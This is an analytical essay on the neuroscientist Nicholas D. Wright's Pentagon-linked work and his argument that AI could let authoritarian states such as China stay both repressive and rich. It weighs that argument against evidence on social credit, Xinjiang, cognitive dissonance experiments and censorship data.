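# Nicholas D. Wright on AI, digital authoritarianism and the global order

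## Nicholas Wright's career and his work for the Pentagon

Nicholas D. Wright (born 1978) is a British neuroscientist and former neurologist who advises the Joint Staff, the Pentagon body that supports the most senior US military officers. He writes about how the brain makes decisions in conflict and how new technologies affect those decisions. People who work on AI governance know him mostly for claiming in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2018 that AI could let large, advanced states make their citizens rich while keeping tight control over them, and that this would start a new contest between types of political regime. Authoritarian rule that relies on digital technology, including AI, for surveillance, censorship and social control is commonly called digital authoritarianism.

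The claim depends on whether AI really delivers both control and growth, and whether the model spreads while democracies resist it. Wright came to these questions from medicine, and his profiles mention no training in Chinese politics or computer science. According to INSS's *Nicholas Wright*, his page at the Institute for National Strategic Studies of the US National Defense University, he has a medical degree and a neuroscience PhD from University College London (UCL), and a degree in health policy from Imperial College London. He practised neurology in London and Oxford, then moved into functional brain imaging, which tracks activity in the brain while a person does a task. He did some of his research at the London School of Economics, in the Department of Government according to CSIS's *Nicholas Wright*. He then worked on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace,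 a Washington think tank.

His later affiliations are easier to date because his publications list them. In 2017 he was at the University of Birmingham's Institute for Conflict, Cooperation and Security. By late 2018 he was at Georgetown University and Intelligent Biology, a consultancy, and in 2019 he also listed UCL and the think tank New America. The newest profile is probably *Dr Nicholas Wright*, from Oxford's Changing Character of War Centre, which lists him at UCL, Oxford, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the National Defense University. It is unclear whether he is still at Georgetown. The Oxford page omits it, but INSS still includes it, as did the Human Risk Podcast (2025) in November 2025. He also advises the software company SAP on AI.

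### Strategic Multilayer Assessment

Wright did the published part of his Pentagon work through Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a Joint Staff programme that gathers outside experts to study strategic problems. NSI, a research company that works on the programme and hosts its publications, says in *Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA) Program* that SMA dates from 2000 and gives planning and decision support on "hard problems" to the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct US forces in the field) and other parts of government. These problems have included deterrence, counter-terrorism and great-power competition. Astorino-Courtois, in *Strategic Multi-layer Assessment (SMA) Report Card*, adds that a project should need several agencies and disciplines and fall outside the core competence of any one service.

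SMA's white papers carry a notice that they represent the contributors' views, not US government policy. A general's preface to one of them is therefore a sign of little more than interest at the Joint Staff.

Wright told Jacobsen in *Can Brain Science Save Democracy?* that he has worked with the US government since President Obama's second term. He first worked on nuclear weapons, where the aim is to influence another person's decisions. He thought policymakers there had neglected the science of decision-making. In 2014 he wrote a paper on neuroscience and deterrence for Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA). Russia seized Crimea that year, and Wright says his clients' attention then began to shift from terrorism to Russia and China. In his account, it was clear by 2017 that Xi Jinping was making China more expansionist abroad and more authoritarian at home. That year he contributed to SMA's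 *Influence in an Age of Rising Connectedness* and wrote a long report of his own.

### Prediction error in the grey zone

*From Control to Influence* (Wright, 2017) best shows his method. It places the grey zone between normal competition among states and what people traditionally think of as war. Because conflict there is limited, neither side can simply remove the other's capacity to choose. Each has to influence the other's choice, so each needs some idea of how the other chooses. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later used his definition of grey zone conflict in an AI programme.

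The main finding he imports from neuroscience is prediction error, which he defines as a subtraction:

prediction error = actual event − expected event

The bigger the error in a prediction, the greater the event's psychological impact and the more it changes what people expect next time. This account of how people and animals learn is well established in the laboratory, and Wright extends it to states. An unexpected blow has a greater psychological impact than an expected one of the same size, and an expected blow that fails to arrive is also a surprise.

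He illustrates this with bombing. German air raids on London in the First World War were small but caused panic because they were so unexpected. Airpower theorists between the wars extrapolated from them that heavy, repeated bombing would paralyse a population. The Blitz was far more destructive than those raids, but it had far less psychological impact than the theorists forecast because Londoners by then expected bombing. In Vietnam, the United States bombed so regularly that it could use a pause as a conciliatory signal. The same rule applies to friendly acts. After Egypt had lost two wars to Israel, President Anwar Sadat made several conciliatory efforts, but it was his novel offer in 1977 to speak in the Israeli parliament that opened the way to reconciliation.

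Wright also explains how escalation can happen by accident. The side that takes an action has inside knowledge of it and so largely predicts its effects. The other side lacks that knowledge, so the action hits it harder than the first side realizes. If it replies in proportion to what it felt, the first side is surprised in turn, and each round lands harder than intended. The opposite technique is "salami slicing", changing the facts in steps too small or too ambiguous to surprise anyone. Wright suggests that the United States counter it by releasing information about such steps in large, intermittent batches, which restores some of the surprise.

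Wright extends findings about individual brains to governments by analogy, and the historical cases illustrate that analogy without testing it. In each case, he already knew the outcome when he inferred what people had expected. Expectations were also not the only difference in London by 1940, which had gained shelters and much better air defences, among other changes. To use the rule, a planner would need to know beforehand what Beijing or Tehran expects, which is the hard part. Wright's tool for that is a "checklist for empathy", a set of questions about the other side's self-interest, sense of fairness, fears, identities, status, expectations and opportunities. The checklist is sensible, but it would probably be just as sensible without the evidence from brain scans.

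In one chapter of the report, Wright notes that Russia and China invest heavily in influencing their own populations, which gives them large, practised forces for influencing others. His Chinese example is the tens of thousands of paid commentators who flood social media when the public posts something unfavourable. A year later he was asking how AI would affect this kind of control.

### From an essay to a book

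*Foreign Affairs* chose the essay, "How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order", as one of its ten best web articles of 2018. That autumn SMA invited Wright to present it, and NSI's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (2018) summarises the talk. Wright described the authoritarian model, examined how feasible it was, using China as the case, and urged the United States to stay active in setting standards for internet governance.

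In December SMA published a white paper edited by Wright, *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2018), by Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues. Air University Press, the US Air Force's academic publisher, published it as a book in October 2019 under the title *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order*. Both versions have the same 24 contributors besides Wright, and both open with pieces by Alexus Grynkewich, then a general on the Joint Staff, and Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy at King's College London. The book has 27 chapters in six parts.

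| Part | Chapters | Subject | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1–4 | The technologies, political regimes and global competition | Nicholas Wright |
| II | 5–8 | The Chinese and Russian models at home | Jeffrey Ding, Samantha Hoffman, Shazeda Ahmed, Jaclyn Kerr |
| III | 9–13 | Export and emulation of the models | Valentin Weber, Laura Steckman, Robert Morgus, James Lewis, Chris Demchak |
| IV | 14–17 | Effects on China's foreign policy | Benjamin Chang, Kacie Miura, Rachel Esplin Odell, Rogier Creemers |
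| V | 18–22 | Military uses and risks | Martin Libicki, Herbert Lin, Elsa Kania, Lora Saalman, Samuel Bendett |
| VI | 23–27 | Stories, visual work and essays | Eleonore Pauwels and Sarah Denton, Lydia Kostopoulos, Jennifer Snow, Natasha Bajema, Regina Joseph |

The mix of contributors matters because Wright is not a China specialist and several of them are. They came from universities such as Berkeley, MIT and Leiden, think tanks, military colleges and, in Snow's case, US Special Operations Command. They do not all share Wright's view. Lewis, for example, contributed an openly sceptical chapter on China's rise.

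Wright's own four chapters set out the framework. The first explains what was new in AI after about 2012, chiefly that machines had become much better at perceiving images, speech and patterns in data. The second sorts AI's effects on the world into three groups: competition between political regimes, which he thought writers had neglected; economic upheaval like that of earlier industrial revolutions; and the "singularity", the idea that AI will exceed human intelligence and escape control. He took the singularity seriously enough to compare it with nuclear weapons, but added that "plenty of other fish also need frying, and a lot sooner". The third chapter covers regimes and the fourth covers the competition between them.

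Two definitions carry most of the weight. A domestic political regime, for Wright, is the government and the institutions of the state together with the structures and processes through which they interact with society. He sorts regimes into three types:

- A liberal democratic regime balances limited government against popular consent. It has checks on the state's power and regular, competitive elections in which all adults can vote.
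- An authoritarian regime exercises authority from above, whether or not the people consent. Unlike a totalitarian one, it does not try to abolish the line between state and civil society, so it may tolerate a good deal of economic and religious freedom.
- A hybrid regime combines features of both. Wright stresses that hybrids are often stable and need not be on their way to becoming something else.

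The thesis depends on the second definition's tolerance of economic freedom, because a regime that abolished private economic life would have trouble making anyone rich. Any type of regime becomes "digital" when the way it functions depends critically on what digital technologies make possible. Wright's examples are China for digital authoritarianism, Russia for the digital hybrid regime and the United States for digital liberal democracy.

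Wright borrows from the political scientist Samuel Huntington the idea that democracy has spread in waves, each followed by a reverse wave. The first reverse wave began in 1922 and cut the number of democracies from about 29 to 12. The second, in the 1960s and 1970s, cut it from 36 to 30. Each produced a new form of authoritarian rule, first fascism and then the "bureaucratic authoritarianism" of Latin America's military governments. Wright proposes digital authoritarianism as the new form for a third reverse wave, now under way. With only two earlier cases, the comparison is more useful for framing the question than as evidence for his proposal.

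Wright defines the global order as a system that covers all of human society and has two components. One is the social institutions around which actors' expectations converge. The other is the distribution of power among the system's main parts, which include states, bodies such as the United Nations, and larger groupings such as the communist bloc during the Cold War. The emphasis on expectations fits his earlier work, in which he describes norms as expectations that surprises change.

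Wright argues that regimes affect the global order by offering rival visions of the future to swing states, the countries not firmly attached to any model. Regimes also shape how governments make foreign policy, and some types may be less prone to war, as in the theory that democracies do not fight one another.

### Minds and machines

Wright's work has since moved back towards neuroscience. Air University Press published *Human, Machine, War* in April 2025. In it, Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie (2025) gather 18 chapters on what they call the "Mind-Tech Nexus", the ways humans and machines interface and converge. Michael Miklaucic is at the National Defense University, and Todd Veazie, a former Navy SEAL officer, directed the SMA office. Wright's own chapters cover how to help people who work with military technology perform better and how an enemy might degrade their performance.

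When Wright and Veazie presented the book to SMA in June, NSI's *The Next US Warfighting Advantage* (2025) recorded six conclusions:

1. The United States must set ethical standards that are high but achievable.
2. Planners should weigh human readiness as well as the readiness of the technology.
3. They should take the interface between user and machine seriously.
4. Innovation must be agile, since nobody can state in advance how people and machines will converge.
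5. Militaries must find and exploit vulnerabilities.
6. Technology will change the character of war but not its nature, which is human.

Most of these are too general to dispute. The second and third are more substantive, because they imply that a military could have the better AI and still lose.

Frank Hoffman, a defence analyst, reviewed *Human, Machine, War* favourably in *Joint Force Quarterly* (Hoffman, 2025). He gave most praise to a chapter by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and objected to another author's emphasis on faster decisions over better information. He found the editors' conclusions more interesting than a second set written by language models. He also highlighted Wright's forecast that militaries will need AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to react at the necessary speed and scale, and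 that "we humans will converge with these technologies". Hoffman has institutional ties to Wright and Miklaucic, having worked until 2024 at the National Defense University, where Miklaucic works and Wright is a fellow.

St. Martin's Press and Pan Macmillan published *Warhead*, a book for general readers, in October 2025. In *Featured Excerpt*, Wright explains that the book covers ten brain regions, one per chapter, from the brainstem up to the frontal pole, an area behind the forehead that helps people think about their own thinking. The opening case is France in 1940, where the German army won despite having fewer trained men, guns, tanks and planes than its opponents.

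AI is a secondary topic in the book. The Kirkus review of *Warhead* highlights its account of sensors that cover armies and produce more data than people can handle, leaving AI to do the analysis. Wright does not expect this to end deception in war. He places AI alongside the telescope and radar and writes that "no technology can ever halt the perceptual arms race between militaries".

Wright went further in an interview with Thought Economics, saying that in a long war between great powers, AI would quite possibly make it feasible to build horrific biological weapons, much as the Second World War produced the atomic bomb. He also called it absurd to think that technology companies could become more powerful than states, because companies depend on governments for protection and power ultimately rests on force. He said this applies to Xi Jinping and Chinese firms as much as to Donald Trump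 and American ones. That view is consistent with the 2018 thesis, in which the state decides what AI is for.

When Wright discussed democracy with Jacobsen, he was less worried about Beijing than a reader of the 2019 book might expect. He accepts that the world is in a "democratic recession", but points out that earlier ones ended. He thinks democracies should direct their information operations abroad and never at their own citizens. China and Russia do try to influence Western societies, he said, but "the bigger danger comes from within".

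## Wright's argument that AI lets authoritarian states grow rich

In 2018 most public debate about AI concerned machines escaping human control or taking people's jobs. Wright focused instead on competition between political regimes, both in his *Foreign Affairs* essay and in his own chapters of the 2019 volume, which he edited and to which Ahmed and colleagues contributed. He thinks failure on any of these three "bundles" of challenges would be catastrophic. He concentrates on regimes because they had received by far the least attention, and does not claim that competition between them is the most dangerous of the three.

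Wright doubts that AI will disrupt economies more than earlier industrial revolutions or the internet did. A driver who loses work to a self-driving car is in much the same position as a shop worker who lost a job to Amazon. Governments can respond with welfare and retraining, although the politics will be hard.

Wright compares the singularity to nuclear weapons. Humanity avoided nuclear war through careful management and luck, and it slowed the spread of the weapons but didn't stop North Korea from getting them. He doubts that anyone could persuade Russian, Chinese or American leaders to stop programmes they consider vital to their security, so he expects that states will have to manage the danger of superintelligent AI imperfectly too. In *AI & Global Governance*, a piece for the United Nations University, Wright (2018) put superintelligence "at least a couple decades away". AI has advanced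 so quickly since then that this estimate is probably the most dated part of his framework. It matters because he treated the other problems as more urgent partly on the basis that they would arrive much sooner.

### The argument in outline

According to Wright, most political theorists believed that a government could either repress its people and stay poor or liberate them and get rich. Some repressive countries grew for a while but eventually stagnated. By "rich" he means income per person, and he limits the claim to large, industrially sophisticated countries. Singapore is therefore not a counterexample, since it is a tiny city state that had an extraordinary first leader. China was not yet a counterexample in 2019 either. Its growth had been remarkable, but Wright thought its path beyond middle income was unclear without more liberalization.

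At its strongest, his argument for why AI changes this goes roughly as follows:

1. Repression has held back large economies in two ways. Watching people is expensive, and crude censorship blocks information that companies and scientists need.
2. AI reduces both costs, because machines can do much of the watching and can censor more narrowly.
3. Poor central planning also hobbled the Soviet economy, and AI could improve planning.
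4. So a large state could plausibly keep tight control and still make its citizens rich.
5. Governments that believe this will feel no pressure to liberalize, and their model will compete with liberal democracy.

Wright made a bolder claim in his December 2018 United Nations University piece, writing that AI had already helped to crack the link between repression and poverty. His evidence was that China's economy had not stagnated while the state used new technology for censorship and surveillance. But China had been growing fast for decades before that, so continued growth is weak evidence that AI made the difference.

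The political scientist Jennifer Lind has since proposed a similar idea, "smart authoritarianism". Hendrix (2026) describes it in *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China* as a strategy for keeping political dominance while limiting the economic damage of repression. That definition doesn't require AI, which raises the question of how much AI adds at each step of Wright's mechanism.

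### How the control would work

The mechanism Wright describes starts with machine perception. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on 1.2 million labelled images and roughly halved the previous best error rate at classifying such images. Wright attributes the advance to faster computers, large labelled datasets and several moderate improvements in algorithms. Soon cheap cameras could recognise faces and phones could recognise speech. This weakened an old limit on surveillance, the need for someone to watch or listen.

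To predict what people will do, rather than just recognise their faces, Wright thinks a state needs to combine two kinds of data. Broad data is the large volume that people generate through phones, platforms and other devices. Ground truth data is high-quality records, such as tax returns, medical files and criminal records, which give the AI labels to learn from. To predict tax evasion, for example, a programmer would start with people whose tax files show whether they paid, train a model to find patterns in their phone data that go with evasion, then run it on everyone else's phone data. Wright cites a Chinese lender, Smart Finance, that reportedly predicts creditworthiness from details such as typing speed and battery level.

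Governments either hold the best labels or regulate who can see them. Wright therefore attributes China's data advantage to its freedom to combine the two kinds of data rather than to its number of users, which American companies can match worldwide. He adds that the intensive monitoring in Xinjiang could supply especially detailed training data.

In Axios' *Orwellian surveillance is changing us, and it's powered by AI*, Wright described surveillance that begins when a person wakes in the night and sends an off-the-cuff text message. Imagine that she is a chemist at a Chinese battery company and that the message complains about a local official. If every part of Wright's system worked, her data might go through it like this:

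1. The messaging platform stores the text, the time, her location and her friend's identity.
2. The state links these to her tax return, her clinic visits and her brother's police record.
3. In the morning she looks for a foreign paper on battery chemistry, and it loads. She looks for news of a strike, and nothing appears.
4. A model compares her data with the data of people whom the police have arrested for protesting, and it raises her risk score.
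5. She hears that the police have questioned a colleague, and she stops complaining by text.
6. She starts to act like a loyal citizen, even in how long she looks at official news on her phone.

The censorship in the third step is selective, blocking politically dangerous information but letting economically useful information through. Wright calls the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet, an early demonstration. It is good evidence that a country can censor politics online and keep growing, but poor evidence that AI makes this possible. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* traces the Firewall to the Golden Shield surveillance project of 1998, long before the advance in perception. AI has probably made the filtering cheaper and more precise since. According to *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*,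 from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the Firewall now also shapes what people see at home, through algorithmic curation and automated censorship. Wright concedes that a selective system will inevitably let citizens see something of the outside world.

Predictive control depends more heavily on AI. Wright compares it to the way Amazon and Google target customers, but with far more data, and to medical AI that finds disease in people who have no symptoms yet. As in medicine, though, screening for something rare produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one person in 10,000 will organise a protest, and that a model is right 99% of the time about organisers and non-organisers alike. In a city of ten million, it would correctly flag 990 of the 1,000 organisers, along with about 100,000 other people. A ruthless government might accept that, but questioning 100 innocent people for every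 organiser would take a lot of work and would disrupt people the economy needs, such as chemists at battery companies.

States have adopted predictive tools anyway. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, list predictive "pre-crime" dashboards among the tools of contemporary surveillance and describe such tools as having no human in the loop, though Wright had expected them to need many people for the foreseeable future. The use of these tools is stronger evidence that states want predictions than that the predictions are accurate.

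Self-censorship needs much less accuracy, because the chemist only has to believe that the model might flag her. Wright suggests that self-censorship was perhaps the most important disciplinary tool of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. It seems to be the strongest part of the mechanism, although the Stasi induced it without AI.

However, self-censorship can make prediction less accurate. If people feign loyalty because they know a model is monitoring them, the model is trained on feigned behavior, and the state finds it harder to tell who is loyal. This would matter less if people came to believe what they professed.

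### Does behaviour build belief?

Wright thinks that making people behave in a certain way would change their attitudes, at least to some extent. In the 2019 volume he points out that attitudes to wearing seat belts changed after governments made people wear them. In the essay he says that making people set out a position makes them more likely to support it, and that the Chinese used this technique on American prisoners in the Korean War. He also mentions salespeople, who get a customer to take a small action before making a bigger request, and cites more than 60 years of research on how people rationalize their behaviour.

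Neither of the main examples is strong. Seat belts save lives, so people had other reasons to change their minds. The Korean War example shows that the captors used the technique, not that it worked.

Psychologists study this question with a standard experiment called induced compliance. They get people to write an essay in favour of something they oppose, then measure whether their attitudes have moved towards it. The usual explanation for such a shift is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own view, which people can relieve by changing the view. On the classic account, the writer has to feel that writing was a free choice, because somebody who was following orders can blame the orders and keep the old opinion. If that account were right, it would be a serious problem for Wright, since a surveillance state relies on compulsion.

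Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the largest test of this so far, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They adapted a 1983 experiment with only ten people in each group. Nearly all the laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the unpopular policy, and most measured attitudes both at least a week before the essay and immediately after it. All three measures below use nine-point scales, and a higher attitude score means more support for the policy.

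| Task | Felt free to decline | Attitude afterwards | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the policy, after a reminder that this is voluntary | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Argue for the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Write about other topics, after a reminder that this is voluntary | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

Free choice made almost no difference, since the shifts in the two groups that argued for the policy differed by about 0.02 standard deviations. Writing the essay did have an effect, as students who wrote it after the reminder moved 0.31 standard deviations further than those who wrote about other topics. The averages for the group that wrote on instruction, which is the group relevant to Wright's argument, imply an effect of about the same size.

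This helps Wright in one respect, because it suggests that compulsion need not cancel the effect. But the effect is small. Students who had just argued for higher fees as instructed still firmly opposed them, at 2.66 out of 9. They also answered straight after writing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shift would last or whether years of repetition would add to it.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to a police state. Students in the instructed group rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale. Critics argued that this was too much choice for a fair test of dissonance theory. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies had reported even more perceived choice in the equivalent group, and that researchers had still read those studies' results as support for the theory. Either way, students who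 feel moderately free poorly represent people who fear the police. None of the laboratories was in China, either. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* sets out a plan to use the same data to test whether culture changes the effect.

Another problem is that the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, an explanation that Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out. Most of the behaviour Wright has in mind involves no arguments. The chemist who looks at official news for the right number of seconds, for example, has not given herself a reason to believe it. Among students who argued for the policy after the reminder, those who felt more conflicted while writing tended to end up with less favourable attitudes, which is discouraging for a regime that wants to convert its opponents.

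The older research was also weaker than Wright's appeal to six decades of it suggests. Nearly all of the earlier induced-compliance experiments listed by Sleegers and colleagues had fewer than 35 people per condition. They stress that their own result does not disprove dissonance theory. Compelled behaviour probably changes attitudes a little, but a surveillance state should expect many more people to comply than to change their views. Fear may be enough for control, so Wright's larger argument can still hold, although the problem of people performing loyalty for the model remains.

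### The case for growth

Wright supports his claim about growth much less fully than his claim about control. Part of his argument is that cheaper, more selective repression does less economic damage. The rest, one short paragraph of the essay, concerns planning. Wright cites Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who argued that with enough information central authorities could predict market forces and direct the economy. AI-assisted planners could respond quickly and in detail to what customers want, whereas Soviet planners issued slow, uniform plans.

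The version in the 2019 volume is more modest. All Western countries already mix some central direction with markets, and Wright suggests that AI could shift the balance while companies and customers still send market signals. He adds in a note that an authoritarian state can back its plans with subsidies, coercion and espionage. This is plausible, but a businessman's prediction is weak evidence, and the overall argument is probably stronger if we assume that China's growth comes mainly from markets.

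### Whether China can and wants to build it

Wright acknowledges that large IT projects often fail and that this one would be enormous, but he still thinks China has the capability. It built the Great Firewall, its companies are among the leaders in AI research, and its citizens carry smartphones at close to Western rates and often pay with them. China also has the money. It spent at least $196 billion on internal security in 2017, 12% more than the year before, and Wright thinks new big-data platforms probably accounted for much of the rise.

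The $196 billion covers all internal security, not just AI. A 12% rise implies an increase of about $21 billion, and Wright infers the share that went to data platforms without giving a breakdown. The budget shows that China could afford such a system, but it is weak evidence of how much of the system China had bought.

Wright concedes that nobody is likely to find a complete blueprint for a digital authoritarian regime. His best evidence of intention is China's 2017 AI Development Plan, which envisages systems that "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and calls AI irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. He also points to the social credit scheme and to Xinjiang as components already under construction. Such a plan is good evidence of what officials wanted but weaker evidence of what they would achieve. Wright adds that intention may not matter much,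 because a government that comes to depend on these systems one at a time will end up with a digital authoritarian regime whether or not it planned one.

### Why the model need only look plausible

Wright's claim that each reverse wave brings a new form of authoritarian rule depends on how the earlier forms differed from their predecessors. Fascism was new in its mass base, its ideology and its effort to penetrate most of society. Latin America's bureaucratic authoritarian regimes differed from earlier military rule partly because they expected to govern indefinitely.

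Huntington (1991) thought that social science could not reliably predict whether a third reverse wave would come, but Wright notes that Huntington did raise the possibility of an "electronic dictatorship". Scholars disagree about whether such a wave has come. Wright follows the think tank Freedom House in seeing a decline in democracy from about 2006, but acknowledges scholars who think that democracy held steady. Plattner (2024), in *Getting Over the Third Wave*, asks whether Huntington's scheme is still useful.

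The timing is also a problem. If the decline began around 2006, it started about six years before the advance in AI that Wright emphasizes, so AI could have strengthened this reverse wave but not started it. Fascism, by contrast, came to power in Italy at the beginning of the first reverse wave.

Wright expects democracies and hybrid regimes to become digital as well, often using the same phones and cameras as authoritarian states. The variants differ in how far the law protects privacy, whether security services watch the whole population, and whether the state may combine company data with its own records. He thinks digital authoritarianism departs most from what came before because recent AI is best at perception, which suits surveillance and censorship. Russia, his example of a digital hybrid, relies less than China on technical censorship and has no technology companies on China's scale.

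Wright writes in the essay that there is "no guarantee" digital authoritarianism will work in the long run, and that it may not need to. Fascism and communism collapsed only after governments had tried them thoroughly, and they shaped much of the twentieth century in the meantime. In the 2019 volume, he argues that AI now gives authoritarian governments a story about why this time will be different. A government that finds the story credible can stop liberalizing and start building a digital authoritarian system long before anyone knows whether it works economically.

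This hedge makes the thesis easier to defend but harder to test. If China stagnated, that would count against the claim that AI makes authoritarian states rich, but not against the claim that governments would compete over the model. Evidence for the weaker claim has to come from what governments believe and do. Wright is also not entirely consistent about what governments would compete over. In the essay he predicts a new "ideological competition", but in the same month he told Axios that digital authoritarianism is "not a new ideology" and that China was exporting "a system of control". The difference matters because a government can buy a system of control without wanting to resemble China in other ways.

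China's rulers would have a reason to build the system even if they doubted it would make the country rich. Wright points out that if growth stalls and China gets stuck at middle income, they will already have perhaps the most powerful means of controlling dissent any state has ever had.

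## Whether AI gives rulers lasting control and growth

Most sceptics argue with the general thesis rather than with Wright in particular. Shazeda Ahmed and Samantha Hoffman wrote chapters for the 2019 volume, and neither chapter mentions him. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) says he took up the subject because he was annoyed by the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI and authoritarian rule would go well together. The objections still apply to Wright, since he also expects surveillance data to make authoritarian rule work better.

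### Social credit without a grade

In the 2018 essay, Wright wrote that China's social credit scheme "will compute an integrated grade" for the conduct of every citizen. By 2019 he had softened this to "various metrics", which also turned out to be an overstatement.

Ahmed studied "credit cities", where local governments and technology companies pool data to judge how trustworthy people and businesses are. Suzhou, a city of 10.6 million, worked with the payments company Ant Financial on a scheme called Osmanthus Points. Residents started with 100 points and could reach 200 by donating blood, volunteering or winning awards. Appearing on a state blacklist lowered the score, but the only penalty for a low score seemed to be missing out on rewards. In Fuzhou, a good score let people rent an umbrella without a deposit. These projects used little or no AI, and lenders and employers did not use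 the scores.

The main obstacle was bureaucratic. Officials complained of "information islands", meaning departments that would not share data, and a new cybersecurity law made some departments more reluctant because they feared punishment for a breach. In a survey of mayors that Ahmed cites, 81% thought it would take about another ten years to fully realize credit cities.

Since then, Beijing has mostly scaled the experiments back. MERICS's *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* found thousands of documents regulating the system but no clear definition of "credit". The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* reports that most of the system never used scores, and that volunteers did the scoring in the towns that had it. In 2019 the national planning body ordered that local points be used only to give rewards. At the end of 2020 the central government restricted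 blacklisting to severe violations. Rongcheng, the best-known site of compulsory scoring, made its scheme voluntary, and German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about the points any more. When researchers asked local officials what social credit was, one asked the researchers to explain it.

China had not enacted its national social credit law as of January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. The latest central plan that the law firm CMS describes dates from April 2026 and is about rating companies.

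One part of the system does impose penalties, and it doesn't need AI. About nine million people are on a blacklist for defying court orders, and they can be barred from planes and high-speed trains. According to The China Story, the list has survived because a single institution, the Supreme People's Court, runs it with a clear remit.

Wright could reply that the predictive control he describes never needed a single grade. It needs linked records, which the state is still working on. According to Human Rights Watch's *china cybercrime bill entrenches censorship surveillance* (2026), a draft law would let police record violations in people's credit files. Chinese Human Rights Defenders warns in *China* (2026) that December's rules on a national digital identity system will probably erode what remains of online anonymity. A common identity would also make it easier to match records across departments.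 But in IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), a Chinese legal scholar discusses adding AI to social credit as a risk to avoid, which suggests that most of this integration has not happened yet.

Samantha Hoffman raises a different objection, that the Party has wanted comprehensive control since long before AI. She traces social credit to "social management", a Leninist process by which the Party tries to manage itself and society. In 1957 the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen was already urging Chinese scholars to apply systems engineering to social problems. Around 2001 Shanghai and other cities began dividing neighbourhoods into grids, each with managers who collected data and dealt with trouble early. The Golden Shield project then made it possible to link hotel check-ins to police databases.

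Wright concedes in his chapter that many components may partly continue older practices. He could reasonably reply that the aim is old and that AI makes it cheaper to achieve, but on that account AI improves a system that already coexisted with fast growth. Hoffman also points to problems that automation doesn't solve. Security agencies don't cooperate well, and officials can turn the tools on rivals inside the Party, as Zhou Yongkang, the security chief who oversaw the expansion of the grids, appears to have done.

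### Xinjiang

Xinjiang is the best evidence that China can link its data when it wants to. PRIO describes a system there that combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI-driven risk scores for the Uyghur population. According to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the region's police platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to internment camps, which they called education and training, and detained another 706 on criminal grounds.

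This answers the claim that information islands make such a system impossible, but it is much weaker support for the thesis as a whole. Wright's case for growth depends on repression becoming cheap and selective, so that the chemist at the battery company keeps working, and interning most of the people a computer flags is far from selective.

Wright thought Beijing could extend the Xinjiang system to the whole country. But he noted in 2019 that the algorithms of the time generalized poorly from one environment to another. A model trained on what makes police suspicious of Uyghur farmers would probably be bad at predicting which engineers in Shenzhen will protest.

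### What a ruler can learn from censored people

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) treat governments as feedback systems that try a policy, look at what happens and adjust. Democratic leaders learn, imperfectly, from elections, newspapers and opposition parties when something is going wrong. Authoritarian leaders suppress those signals and rely more on statistics, and officials whose careers depend on the statistics have a reason to fake them.

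For example, China built an online system for reporting disease after the SARS outbreak of 2003. When a new illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials bypassed the system, punished a doctor who had raised the alarm and kept reporting no new cases until important political meetings were over. In Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he had promoted as a success for big data and AI, some officials improved their figures by moving poor villagers into city apartments.

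Farrell and colleagues expect machine learning to make this worse. If police train a model on arrest records, it learns which groups they already suspect. They then arrest more people from those groups, and the new arrests seem to confirm that the model was right. Software that deletes complaints faster also deletes information the government could have used. Democracies have biased models too, but there the people a model harms can protest in public with some chance of success.

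Farrell says himself that the essay made plausibility claims and that nobody should have staked their life on it. He finds better evidence in a study by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California San Diego. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a real Chinese social media company. He then simulated how well an AI system could learn to identify sensitive posts under different training data:

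- Adding more posts from Weibo barely helped. Its users censor themselves, so even a huge sample contains little of what they might say in a crisis, which is when censors most need the system to work.
- Adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language users of Twitter improved accuracy significantly, because those users wrote things that people on Weibo would not.

So censorship degrades the data that automated censorship needs, and free speech abroad partly repairs it. This is the same problem as feigned loyalty, but here the evidence comes from real posts.

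Wright has a good reply to Yang's result, because a censor can use the foreign data. Modern language models also learn from enormous amounts of text from the open internet, which probably includes plenty of dissident writing in Chinese. That should help them recognise forbidden speech, but it should help much less with finding out what silent people in Henan think, because Chinese speakers on Twitter are a poor sample of them.

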